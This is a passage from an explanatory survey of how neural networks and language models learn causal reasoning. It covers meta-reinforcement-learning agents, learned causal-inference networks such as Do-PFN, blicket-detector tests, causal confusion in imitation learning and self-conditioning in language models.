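An agent in a physical environment also typically has no action of the form "intervene on X", as Lansdell (2020) points out in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*. A robot sends currents to its motors, so to test whether moving a cup sets off an alarm, it needs a sequence of movements that shifts the cup without also knocking the table. Lansdell thinks this correspondence between movements and interventions would be hard to program by hand, and that agents should learn it.

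### OpenAI Five

In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a causally complicated game, without a causal module. It was a recurrent neural network, which carries a running state from one moment to the next, and OpenAI trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Over ten months it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against copies of itself. Programmers scripted a few decisions, such as which items to buy, but they didn't give it a causal diagram of the game.

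Many correlations in Dota are misleading. For example, teams that attack the enemy's base usually win, but partly because teams tend to attack when they are already ahead. Someone who studied only the results might conclude that a team should attack at once. OpenAI Five avoided this mistake because it chose its moves partly at random, so in similar situations it sometimes attacked and sometimes didn't. Training made attacking more likely only where it led to better results than the alternatives from the same position.

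This is good evidence that ordinary training can give a network a great deal of accurate knowledge about the effects of its actions. It is weaker evidence about causal reasoning in general, because the network learned about only one game, over far more play than any person could manage. When the game's publisher changed the rules, OpenAI had to train the program further. A person who is good at causal reasoning can also work out how an unfamiliar game works. Developers now use reinforcement learning largely to train language models, on a much wider range of tasks.

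### Learning how to find causes

Meta-learning is a way to train for that second ability. Suppose a network has to open a door by pulling the right one of five levers. If the third lever always works, training will store that fact in the network's weights. But if the working lever changes at random in every episode, no stored answer is right more than a fifth of the time, and the network can do better only by trying levers, remembering which one worked and using it. A network trained to do this has learned a procedure for discovering causes, rather than one causal fact.

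In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether this would work for problems with hidden confounders. They described their result as the first direct demonstration that causal reasoning can arise from reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the environment.

Each episode took place in a new miniature world with five variables. Each of the ten pairs of variables had a positive link, a negative link or no link, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible causal diagrams. The links never formed a loop. A variable's value was the sum of its causes' values, with the sign reversed for negative links, plus a little noise. The agent could see only four variables. The fifth had no causes of its own but could affect any of the others, so it was often a confounder.

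Each episode had five steps. The agent gathered data in the first four, the information phase. In the last, the quiz, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, because the agent picked the variable at −5 a quarter of the time and the others averaged zero. Avoiding that variable earned about zero. To earn more, the agent had to know how the intervention would affect the others.

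In one world of this kind, the hidden variable H raises A, A lowers B, and both A and B lower D. C is not connected to anything. The environment sets B to −5.

| Variable | Average value when B happens to be −5 | Average value when someone sets B to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.33 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.67 | 5 |

When B happens to be very low, A is probably high, because a high A normally pushes B down. But forcing B down doesn't change A. A player who knew every correlation but none of the causes would pick A, expecting 3.33, and earn about zero, while one who knew the diagram would pick D and earn 5.

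Dasgupta and colleagues ran several versions of the information phase. *Meta-reinforcement learning of causal strategies* (Dasgupta, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later workshop paper by many of the same researchers, explains the differences using the question of whether smoking causes cancer. An observational agent sees a random sample of people, with their smoking habits and health. A conditional agent can ask to see people who happen to smoke heavily. An interventional agent sees the results of a trial that assigned people to smoke. In the miniature worlds, a conditional agent chose a variable and saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5, whereas an interventional agent set the variable to 5.

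In the counterfactual version, the agent intervened as before, but the quiz was about its last observation. The agent had to pick which variable would have been highest on that occasion if the environment had set a different variable to −5. The noise stayed the same, so an agent could do better by working out what the noise had been.

All the agents had the same design, a recurrent network with 192 units in its memory layer. The researchers trained eight copies of each agent, froze the weights, and tested them on 408 diagrams that had not appeared in training, even in a version with the variables relabelled.

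### What the agents learned

Dasgupta and colleagues compared the conditional agent with an ideal player that knew every correlation exactly but ignored causes, like the one who picks A in the table. The agent earned significantly more (p = 0.00006, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference). It had this advantage only when the variable in the quiz had causes of its own, as one would expect from a causal reasoner, because that is when seeing a value and setting it have different implications. In the workshop paper, the advantage disappeared when the hidden variable was a confounder, as it should for an agent with only passive data.

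Interventions helped mainly in those confounded cases. Across all test problems, the interventional agent did only marginally better than the conditional one (p = 0.06), but the difference was clear where there was a hidden confounder (p = 0.00001). In the workshop paper, the interventional agent scored almost as well as the best possible causal player. Agents that chose their own experiments also did better than agents given random ones, so training had taught them what to investigate as well as how to interpret the results.

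The counterfactual agent beat the interventional one (p = 0.00002), but only on problems where several variables tied for the highest average and the noise decided which was best. The advantage was small. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so if three unconnected variables all average zero, knowing which one has the highest noise adds about 0.08 points, while a correct answer in the table scores 5. The theorems about competent agents suggested that ordinary goals need not reward counterfactual reasoning, and here it helped only because the experimenters had reused the noise.

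The interventional agent could have reached its near-perfect score by remembering its own experiments. It had four steps and four visible variables, so it could set each variable to 5 once. In the example, setting B to 5 would have sent D to about −5 and left A near zero. The quiz sets B to −5, and since every effect in these worlds is proportional to its cause, the agent only has to recall that step and reverse the signs. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest it as a reason the interventional agent did better than the conditional one even without confounders. Adapting a remembered result is a sensible way to answer a causal question, but it doesn't require anything like a causal diagram.

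In a further experiment, each variable depended on its causes' values plus their squares. A cause set to 5 contributes 5 + 25 = 30, and one set to −5 contributes −5 + 25 = 20, so reversing the signs no longer works. An interventional agent trained on these worlds still did much better than one that could only observe. The agents ranked in the same order with six variables, which allow about 14 million diagrams.

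Judged by their behaviour, these agents showed modest causal reasoning at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, on new diagrams from the same family as those they were trained on. The original paper's claim that they "learned to perform do-calculus" is too strong. The conditional agent used more than correlations, but it fell well short of the best possible score, and the experiments did not examine how it reached its answers.

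### How close training comes to the ideal

It is easier to tell whether meta-training finds a good procedure or a collection of tricks on simpler tasks, where mathematicians know the best possible procedure. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with correct probabilities for the situations it might face, updates them perfectly as evidence arrives, and acts to maximise its expected reward. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four tosses, a Bayes-optimal predictor gives the next head a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. It needs to remember only the number of heads and tails.

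In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks of this type and four gambling tasks. In the gambling tasks, the agent had 20 turns on two slot machines with unknown payouts and had to balance trying both against playing the one that looked better. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on this behaviour.

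The researchers also compared the internal states of the trained networks with those of the optimal agents. They trained a small translator network to convert the optimal agent's state, such as its counts of wins and losses, into the trained network's state at the same moment. They then checked whether the trained network would produce the right output from the translated state. It did in nearly every case, and translation in the opposite direction also worked. The trained networks therefore seem to have tracked the same information as the optimal agents, although nobody had programmed them to count.

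This result makes it more plausible that training could produce a proper inference procedure when the tasks require one, but it doesn't show that Dasgupta's agents were optimal, because none of these tasks involved a confounder. The procedure is also optimal only for the mix of tasks in training. A network trained on coins with every possible bias will be slower to recognise a fair coin than one trained mostly on fair coins. More recent work applies the same principle to larger networks and to causal questions.

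### Causal inference learned from simulations

In 2025 two groups built networks that estimate the effects of actions from a table of data that was not in their training set. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained theirs, *Do-PFN*, on millions of simulated structural causal models. For each model, a computer generated a table of passive observations and simulated an intervention. The network received the table but never the causal diagram, and predicted the result of the intervention. Gradient descent reduced its prediction error.

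Do-PFN is a transformer with 7.3 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models, and it was trained in 48 hours on a single graphics card. Its design is close to that of TabPFN, an existing network that predicts missing entries in tables, and the main change was a marker showing which column contains the treatment. Schölkopf, whose work on independent mechanisms Goyal and Bengio drew on, is a co-author.

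Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal diagram, with 100 simulated datasets for each. It predicted the results of interventions better than standard prediction methods and about as well as methods that were given the true diagram. The most informative comparison was with Dont-PFN, a network trained on the same simulated models to predict what happens when no one intervenes. The only important difference between the two networks was what they were trained to predict, and Do-PFN did much better.

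CausalPFN, the other network, works in a similar way but assumes that the table includes every confounder. Given only the shorts and ice cream columns of the diary, a network that assumes no hidden confounders should predict 0.74 for do(shorts). A network whose training included hidden confounders may predict something else. If the sun causes both shorts and ice cream in half of the simulated worlds that could have produced this diary, and shorts cause ice cream in the other half, its best prediction is (0.5 + 0.74)/2 = 0.62. If the sun caused both in 90% of those worlds, the best prediction would be about 0.52. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that more diary entries would not distinguish the two explanations, so the network's prediction depends on the mix of worlds that its designers chose.

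Robertson and colleagues say that Do-PFN's success depends on how well its simulated models match the real world. They also report that its predictions were suitably uncertain when a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to determine. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) criticizes such networks for giving only a single estimate, with no warning when an effect is confounded. This is unfair to Do-PFN, which predicts a range of outcomes with probabilities, but it is partly justified for yes-or-no outcomes, where the prediction is a single number such as 0.62. A user can't tell from that number whether the effect is known to be 0.62 or could be either 0.5 or 0.74, in which case only an experiment would help.

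Later comparisons have been mixed. Stith and colleagues found that pre-trained causal networks match or beat leading methods that need fresh training for every problem, although one of the three researchers had helped to develop CausalPFN. In *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 worlds, varying which variables the networks could see while keeping the true effect the same, and found that no pre-trained causal network was consistently best. CausalPFN's estimates also changed when the researchers reversed the confounder's influence, even though the treatment's effect stayed the same. When they doubled that effect, Do-PFN's estimates did not follow it properly.

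In three of the four main set-ups, the most accurate method combined TabPFN with a causal procedure written by statisticians. On a separate test that used real patient data with simulated treatments, the average squared error was 1.11 for the best combination, 3.24 for CausalPFN and 31.48 for Do-PFN. CausalPFN had the lowest error on one dataset about job training, so the ranking is far from settled. The combined method also had an advantage in some set-ups, because its procedure specified the causal role of each variable, while Do-PFN and CausalPFN received the extra variables as ordinary columns.

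The successful combination is the one Shpitser described in 2018, in which people design the causal analysis and use a neural network as a subroutine. Do-PFN shows that gradient descent can also learn the analysis itself, at least for data that resemble the simulations it was trained on. The learned analysis is currently often less reliable than the hand-written one.

### Language models as experimenters

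Do-PFN and CausalPFN take tables of data as input and do not choose experiments. Researchers now test whether language models can choose experiments, often with versions of the blicket detector. The agent decides which objects to put on the detector, observes whether it lights up, and eventually has to identify the blickets and the rule that determines when it lights up.

The rule matters because some machines light up for any one blicket and others need two together. Suppose there are ten objects, two of them blickets, and the machine needs both. Testing the objects one at a time fails ten times, and an agent that expects one blicket to be enough will conclude that there are none. To find them, it has to consider that the rule might be different, then either start testing the 45 possible pairs or put all ten objects on the machine and remove them one by one, which takes at most 11 tests.

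*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably worked out the rule when any one blicket could activate the machine, but failed when it needed two. Young children explore with fewer preconceptions, but human adults tend to make the same mistake as the models, so the failure does not show that language models lack something all adults have. It resembles people's trouble with the magic eggs, where the hard part was thinking of the right rule. The models in that study are also at least a year old, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

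An agent may do badly because it chooses poor experiments or because it misreads good ones. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes a way to separate these two problems in people. One group of 102 people explored a blicket-type machine freely, while each person in another group saw the results of a matched explorer's tests. The watchers' data are as free of confounding as the explorers', because the explorers could not see the hidden rule when they chose what to test. A learner can therefore get causal data without acting, as long as nothing hidden influences both the choice of test and its result. The researchers also gave several language models 48 trials each on the same rules.

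Many similar tests have appeared. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which examines how language-model agents acquire and use causal evidence, cites others that limit the number of interventions, set causal problems inside games, or have agents run a whole scientific investigation.

Causal puzzles are also available as training material. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated tasks for reinforcement learning, includes blicket problems in which a model reads the results of earlier tests and predicts whether a new combination will light the detector, answering "on", "off" or "undetermined". One sample problem asks what a yellow rubber cylinder will do, but the listed results already show that it lit the detector by itself, so a model can look up the answer. A better question from the same list would be whether the red metal cylinder lights the detector alone. It lit the detector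 together with a yellow metal sphere, and no test separates the two, so the right answer is "undetermined". Training on many problems of the first kind would reward very little causal reasoning, even though their instructions include the word "causal".

*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents should inspect data and explain methods but not decide what causes what, because users cannot tell whether a model's claim rests on the data or on something it has read. This advice is sensible for a scientist who has only passive observations, but less persuasive for an agent that runs an experiment, since other people can check the results.

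### Did the designers put the knowledge in?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that people supplied the causal knowledge. Dasgupta's agents received a ready-made list of variables and actions that set exactly one variable at a time, which Lansdell says real agents lack. The quiz rewarded them only for predicting interventions. The simulated worlds also had convenient regularities, such as links that ran only from earlier variables to later ones in a fixed order. If the agents always saw the variables in that order, training could have taught them that a later variable never causes an earlier one, making the direction of a link much easier to find.

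But the researchers did not give the agents the test diagrams, a strategy for choosing experiments or a rule for interpreting the results. Dasgupta and colleagues emphasise that the agents in every condition had the same architecture and differed only in their data. Some learned to reason from passive observations and others learned to resolve confounders by intervening, so the differences between them came from training. This supports the view that networks learn the causal reasoning their tasks reward. It also means that the people who choose the tasks strongly influence what networks learn.

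Meta-training also seems to produce something like the "inborn template" that Pearl credited to babies. Training across thousands of worlds gives the network a general template, and the network fills in the details of a particular world during the four steps of an episode. Pearl might reply that the template came from the people who built the worlds. He would be partly right, but they did not have to build it into the network.

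The sceptic's case is stronger against Do-PFN. Its designers wrote a program that generates structural causal models, intervenes in them, and calculates the answers that the network learned to reproduce. They had to understand what an intervention is to write that program. Do-PFN is therefore good evidence that a nearly standard transformer can learn causal inference, but not that a search would find causal inference if its designers knew nothing about it.

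An agent that acts can see the results of its actions, so it doesn't need a simulator to calculate the right answers. If it pulls a lever, the door opens or stays shut regardless of what the agent's designers understand about causes. OpenAI Five learned this way from a game made for entertainment. However, an environment that wasn't designed to teach causal reasoning may contain shortcuts that make such reasoning unnecessary, so success there is harder to interpret. The clearest evidence comes from tasks built around causal models, and that makes it the most open to the sceptic's objection.

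A better test would train an agent on a wide range of tasks not chosen to teach causal reasoning, then give it an unfamiliar system with a hidden confounder. Language-model agents come closest to this, but before they act, they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing about causes.

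## Learning causes by copying

Developers first train language models to imitate human writing. Learning about causes this way is harder than learning by acting, because a recording shows what an expert did but not why. A program that chooses a man's clothes by tossing a coin can rule out the weather as a cause of the choice. But a program that watches a driver brake has to work out whether the driver was reacting to a pedestrian, a road sign or a shout from the back seat.

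The standard method is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert could see, and then lets the network act on its own predictions. Conditions change once the network takes over, because each situation then follows from the network's earlier actions instead of the expert's.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the danger with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

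An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour the light. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, when a pedestrian is in the road, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when the light is still on. It is right on the other 198 frames, or 99% of the time. A network that looks for pedestrians but misjudges 2% of frames is less accurate. But a car that follows the light will never brake, because the light is off when the car sets out and comes on only after braking.

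The 1% of recorded frames that the shortcut gets wrong are some evidence against it. A network that recognised pedestrians perfectly would make no errors. Whether training produces such a network depends on how hard pedestrians are to recognise and how much data there is.

De Haan and his co-authors tested the effect on five simple control tasks, including three Atari games and a simulated one-legged robot. In the games, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One received the ordinary screen, and the other received the screen with a number in the corner showing the previous action. Across the tasks, networks with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the number was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at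 playing.

de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one driving network received the car's past positions and the other did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

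A developer who compared the two networks only on recordings would have chosen the one that crashed more.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, a single network learns to imitate the expert under every hypothesis about which variables matter. For each training example, the computer hides a random selection of the variables and gives the network a list of the hidden ones. With the 30 variables used for Pong, there are 2^30, or about a billion, selections. In the second stage, the network plays whole episodes under different selections, and a regression estimates how much each variable adds to the score. On the two simplest tasks, the method identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

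In the second stage, the learner can instead ask the expert what to do when the hypotheses disagree, although this did not work on the Atari games. Both versions go beyond pure imitation, because the learner has to act or ask questions. The method also needs a description of the scene in which causes and distractions are separate variables, and it did worse when the researchers mixed these variables together.

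*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests used simplified environments, with the misleading variable added on purpose. Its own method needs only recordings but targets one known shortcut, repeating the previous action.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The driver's reason for braking was visible in the recording, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) considers experts who act on information the learner never sees. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. The recordings show the expert opening each box half the time and finding a prize every time.

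A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, learns this pattern perfectly and predicts correctly when the expert chooses. But if the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in its data the prize was always in the box that someone opened. Ortega and his co-authors call this a self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the result. It did not affect the model's choice.

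The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which provides no information about where the prize is:

P(prize | open box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The same mistake can build up over many steps. In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator starts by giving each machine a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

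(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.08

So the deluded imitator loses and becomes more confident in the machine. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. The deluded imitator settled on the best machine in only one run, and in another it played a bad machine 19 times out of 20. With interventions, the imitator was playing the best machine most of the time by the end of all three runs.

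A language model is in the same position when it reads its own earlier output. Ortega and his co-authors imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer corrects it, and it agrees that the menu is tacos, but it says cheeseburgers again the next time the customer asks. In human text, someone who states what is on a menu has usually seen it, so the model treats its own guess as evidence of what is on the menu. The error is small only when the rest of the conversation makes the facts clear.

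A model can learn the repair during training if an expert is present. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes its own, and the expert reveals what they would have done. The next step continues from the model's action, so the model learns what to do after choices made without the expert's hidden knowledge. Ortega and his co-authors call this counterfactual teaching.

This does not work with recordings alone. If the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. In another recording the expert may open box 2 first, but the prize may be in a different place. More recordings do not help, and in 2021 Ortega and his co-authors called learning from recordings under these conditions an open problem.

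### The case against scaling up passive training

In 2022, the AI researchers Robert Kirk and David Krueger extended this worry to large models in general, in the essay that the example of sun, shorts and ice cream comes from. They questioned the idea that developers could reach very capable AI mainly by training larger networks on larger fixed datasets to minimize average prediction error.

Their argument starts from the fact that no dataset records every cause. If a network cannot see the sun, it predicts ice cream best by relying on shorts. One might expect more varied data to correct this, but Kirk and Krueger argued that it would not. In the man's old town, he bought ice cream on 370 of the 500 days he wore shorts. In the dull town, he did so on 90 of 180. A network trained on 1,000 days from each, with no label for the town, would learn

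P(ice cream | shorts) = (370 + 90) / (500 + 180) = 0.68

This is wrong in both towns, where the right figures are 0.74 and 0.5. Adding days from either town only moves the estimate between those two figures. The network needs either a label for the town or the weather, or training data with the same share of sunny days as the place where people will use it.

Finally, once people use such a model to make decisions, its choices create conditions that were not in the data. If it hands out shorts to sell ice cream, it breaks the link between shorts and sun that its predictions relied on. Kirk and Krueger concluded that passive training, even at a very large scale, would plausibly leave a model confused about much of how the world works.

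They thought confusion was likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, but less likely to stop them from becoming highly competent. They were most uncertain about fine-tuning, a further and usually much shorter round of training on more specific data. If fine-tuning suddenly removed a model's confusion, they expected its abilities to jump.

The calculation about the two towns proves less than it might seem to, because nobody could accurately predict ice cream from shorts without knowing the town's weather, however well they understood the causes. Kirk and Krueger accepted this, and said the advantage of a correct causal model is that it gives the right advice about handing out shorts. Real text also contains many clues to its origin. One commenter suggested that a network might learn to estimate whether a passage came from Reddit, which would partly replace the missing label.

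### Can a network infer what it cannot see?

Another commenter objected that a deep network can discover hidden variables by itself. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream become more or less common together, the network may infer that they share a cause. The commenter compared this to Gregor Mendel, who inferred hidden factors of inheritance that he could neither see nor alter. A defender of the essay replied that a network could guess at such variables, but that labels or interventions would be needed to tell which guesses were right. Mendel had needed interventions too, the defender said, and had made them by deliberately crossing his pea plants.

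How much a network can learn about causes without interventions depends on how many variables it observes. A record of two yes-or-no variables provides three independent frequencies. A model with a hidden yes-or-no cause has five unknowns, one for the cause's own frequency and two for each variable it affects, so the record cannot determine them. A record of four variables provides 2^4 − 1 = 15 independent frequencies, while a model with a single hidden cause has 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 unknowns. If nine values reproduce all fifteen frequencies, a learner that favors simple explanations has good reason to infer the hidden cause.

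The commenter who mentioned Reddit made a similar argument about scale. Larger networks compress their data better, and the true causes should compress it better than accidental correlations. This is plausible, but it relies on an inductive bias towards simplicity, because the Causal Hierarchy Theorem guarantees that causally different models will fit the same data.

### Causal knowledge in text

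Owain Evans, who studies language models, made a different objection. People write about causes all the time, casually and in academic papers. To predict this writing, a model has to learn general principles, such as "correlation is not causation", and particular facts, such as "the moon causes tides". Evans thought that when a model with this knowledge began to interact with the world, it could make reasonable guesses about what would happen, and that some reinforcement learning would improve those guesses. He added that he knew science from books and papers and had not run rigorous controlled experiments of his own.

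Another participant replied that people understand causes because they experiment from birth, by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. Evans conceded that his comparison with people was more speculative. But he pointed out that a baby's experiments mostly teach basic physics, and teach less about probabilistic relationships among three or more variables. The modern understanding of such relationships took centuries to develop, and people who haven't been taught it often draw false conclusions about causes.

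The essay's defender thought it highly plausible that models would learn to imitate how humans discuss causes, but doubted that they would do so robustly. The defender was more sceptical that a model's internal reasoning would use what the model had read, and wanted to see this demonstrated. Evans cited the success of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on mathematical word problems it had not been specially trained for. The defender was much more optimistic about models that could use external tools, as current models routinely do.

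Evans's point is strong for known causes. A model can learn that smoking causes cancer by reading it, just as people do. It is less clear that reading about old discoveries teaches a model how to make new ones.

### Copying an experimenter

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn how to experiment solely from records of earlier experiments, then run successful new ones. Two of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 meta-reinforcement learning experiments, and the simulated environments were similar. Each had five variables, A to E, with a new causal diagram in every episode. The agent had enough steps to set each variable once and observe the effects. It then had to make one named variable as high as possible.

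This time, the agent learned to predict the actions of an expert program instead of learning from rewards. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out the diagram from the results and chose the best intervention. In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test episodes, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The agent had a separate input and action for each variable, so it could not simply apply what it knew about A and B to D and E.

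The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations. The third repeated the earlier action that had given the highest value, and the fourth chose the action that had changed the target most, reversing its sign if necessary. The agent's choices matched the best possible strategy more closely than any of these. It had to run its own experiments to do this, because watching the variables was not enough.

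A harder version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The expert experimented only on those five. The researchers kept some sets of five out of training, and the agent still experimented correctly on them, setting each relevant variable once and leaving the others alone.

In a third set of tasks, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the agent had to find out which of the three mattered. To run an experiment, it used a magic wand to make an object unique in one respect and then picked that object up. Agents learned to do this much better if they also had to predict sentences explaining the result of each experiment.

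In a related test without experiments, the rewarded object was always unique in its colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the actions and rewards which property mattered. Explanations supplied that information. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the object with the unique texture.

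Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the magic wand task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example episodes in which only two of the three properties ever mattered, followed by a new episode in which the third did. Chinchilla solved these new episodes reliably only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the first two properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning without needing such examples in the prompt.

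### Why this does not break the limit on passive data

These agents learned passively, but the recordings they learned from contained interventions and their results, so the data were not purely observational. The agents could also intervene for themselves in the test. Lampinen and his co-authors point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The same is true of an online account of how a programmer found a bug by changing one line at a time.

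The result is also consistent with Ortega's analysis, because the expert in the miniature worlds had no secret knowledge and based its final choice on experiments that the learner could also see. Suppose the expert with the two boxes did not know where the prize was, and tapped each box to listen for a croak before opening the quiet one. A model could copy both steps and would find the prize as often as the expert. The model would fail only if the recording left out information the expert acted on.

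Human writing contains both kinds of record. A laboratory report describes what the scientist did and saw, but a model trained on a confident restaurant review has no access to the meal it describes. Imitation can therefore teach a model both a good procedure for finding causes and a habit of stating things it cannot know. Lampinen and his co-authors expected models with some active training to develop more robust strategies than models trained only passively. The worlds they tested were small and allowed only a few kinds of experiment.

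### Robots since 2025

Kirk and Krueger's prediction has a mixed record in robotics and games, where developers still rely heavily on imitation. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) present the best evidence against it in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They built a small version of the brake-light problem, in which a network's inputs were whether there was an obstacle, whether the brake light was on, and three random numbers. Deeper networks learned to brake for the obstacle faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though the right rule was simple enough for it to represent.

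Yue and colleagues then trained models with between 150 million and 1.2 billion weights to play video games from recordings of people. To test whether a model was using the images or just continuing its previous actions, they replaced about half of the images with others from the same game and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger models and models trained on more data relied more on the images, except when the dataset was very small. This measure is limited because a model could still rely on the wrong part of an image. In both experiments the real cause was usually visible, whereas Kirk and Krueger were concerned with hidden causes. The results therefore show that scale can help a network use a visible cause, but not that it can make up for missing information.

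More data can also make things worse. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied robot models trained on more than a million recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three such models went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the training data. Each laboratory had its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks, so a model could often select the right actions from the scene without using the instruction.

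Adding variety to training data helps only if it breaks the misleading correlations in that data. Xing and colleagues filmed a real robot arm doing one task from one camera position and a second task from another. A model trained on these recordings succeeded in only 20% of trials when they swapped the positions. Success rose to 75% after they added recordings of a third task from both positions. In a simulation, however, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten reduced success to zero, because each task had its own position, so position and task were still correlated.

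*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which turn images and instructions into movements still often rely on irrelevant features of a scene. With a new training method, their model succeeded in 69.1% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a test that varies such features. This was 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that a robot model's susceptibility to visual shortcuts varies widely with the vision-language model it is built on, and that a training method which discourages these shortcuts often eliminates them.

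Some shortcuts remain no matter how much data there is. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) added a small network to correct a robot's main model, and trained the network on moments when a human operator took over. Suppose the main model proposes moving a joint to 7 degrees and the operator moves it to 10. The small network should learn to add 3. But if it receives the proposal as input, it can learn to predict the operator's 10 degrees from the images and subtract the proposed 7. This fits the training data perfectly but discards everything the main model has learned.

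In a simulated task, the main model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself, 40% with a correcting network that saw its proposals, and 95% with one that did not. Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They also had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, direct a simulated robot through text commands. They chose the task because a specialised robot model did badly at it when the camera or starting position changed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.8% of the time before receiving any corrections. Its training included far more than robot recordings, so this result provides little evidence about imitation alone, but it shows that the shortcuts of specialised models do not limit learned systems in general.

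### Language models since 2025

Something like Ortega's self-delusion also appears in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, a model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new error at turn 100. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

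Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. A text full of mistakes will probably contain more, because its author is usually careless. Larger models could keep track of the total for longer, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. That result supports Kirk and Krueger's doubts about scale.

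Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also summarizes these findings as showing that self-conditioning does not depend on scale and that thinking removes it. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in a single turn, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

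Developers usually train thinking models further by reinforcement learning, the kind of fine-tuning that Kirk and Krueger were unsure about. If Ortega is right, this should help, because the model continues from its own words and is rewarded based on where they lead. It can learn that its own earlier statements are not evidence from someone who knew the answer. But a thinking model can also avoid its old mistakes by recalculating the total from the beginning, and we can't tell from Sinha's experiment which of these explains the improvement.

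## How language models do on causal tests

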